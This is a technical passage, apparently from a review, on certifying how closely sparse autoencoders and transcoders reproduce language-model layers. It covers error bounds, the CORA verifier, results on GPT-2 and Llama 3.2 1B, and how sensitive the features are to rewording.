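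People had to write these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to automate them with a crosscoder, a network that describes the activations of many layers with a single set of features. The proof computes an upper bound on the error after each layer. If a layer can magnify an existing error K times, the new bound is K times the previous one plus any error the layer adds. With K = 3 and an added error of 0.1 in every layer, the bound after ten layers is about 2,950. For the small story-writing models in the paper, the method gives a useful guarantee within a single feed-forward layer but not for the whole model.

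### Certified gaps in language models

Ladner and Althoff study sparse autoencoders and *transcoders* as readable replacements for parts of language models. The sparse autoencoders here rewrite the residual stream, while transcoders use a few active features to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output. A replacement is *δ-equivalent* to the original in a region if, for every vector in that region, each coordinate of their outputs differs by at most δ. If δ were zero, the replacement would describe the original exactly there.

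To build a region, they take a sentence, replace words with synonyms, record the vectors that a layer produces at a chosen later word, and take the smallest box that contains them. They then combine the layer and its replacement into one network that outputs their difference. The verifier, CORA, computes a set that contains every possible difference and may contain others. A search finds the smallest δ that CORA can certify, and attacks that look for the vector in the box with the largest difference give a lower bound on δ.

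The paper's main theorem is that this procedure never certifies a δ that is too small if CORA itself is correct. The proof assistant Lean checked the steps that Ladner and Althoff added to CORA. The theorem also bounds the running time, which grows at most in proportion to the number of features. A typical check of one layer for one sentence took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop. The method could also handle an autoencoder with 131,072 features for Llama 3.2 1B. In that model's layer 1, with one word replaced, the median δ lies between 0.055 and 0.225.

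For GPT-2, the certified gap in layer 1 was below 1, about as large as the changes that the new wording causes in the residual stream. The gap grew in later layers, but so did the errors that the attacks found, so the verifier's conservative bounds only partly explain the growth. Part of it may also occur because δ is an absolute difference and values in the residual stream tend to grow with depth.

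The size of the region has a dramatic effect. For the GPT-2 autoencoder in layer 6, Ladner and Althoff also used boxes in which every coordinate could change by the same amount:

| Largest change per coordinate | Median certified δ | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

The retraining penalizes the size of the set that the verifier computes. On the boxes built from synonyms, it lowered the certified δ by about 90% and cut the average number of active features from 74 to 14. But it also made the reconstruction of the original sentences slightly worse and increased the certified gap for the smallest boxes in the table.

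The paper's most striking claim is that a harmless change of wording can replace the features a safety auditor would read. In the worst layer of GPT-2, changing one word left only about eight or nine of the autoencoder's 20 strongest features in place, and rephrasing the whole sentence left about two. The transcoder was more stable, keeping about 16 and 11 respectively. However, these figures come from attacks that may choose any vector in the box, including vectors that no actual rewording produces. In the main example, the rewording replaces "someone" with "somebody", but it took a further search inside the box to find a vector at which the features related to biology disappeared, so the example doesn't show that changing the word is enough.

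Some of the instability also comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next token for 21% of the single-word replacements. A faithful description should change when the model's prediction does. Even after retraining, the verifier could guarantee only that two or three of the top 20 features stay in place.

Ladner and Althoff hope to verify a whole model by chaining its layers together. This requires every output that a layer can produce from inputs in its box to fall inside the next layer's box. In layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are still about five times too small.

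The same check could use a symbolic formula in place of the transcoder, as long as the verifier can bound the formula's output. The verifier could not certify any δ for a formula containing a reciprocal whose denominator can reach zero within the box. The check would be a useful test of the formulas that Tan and colleagues fitted to Qwen's feed-forward layers.
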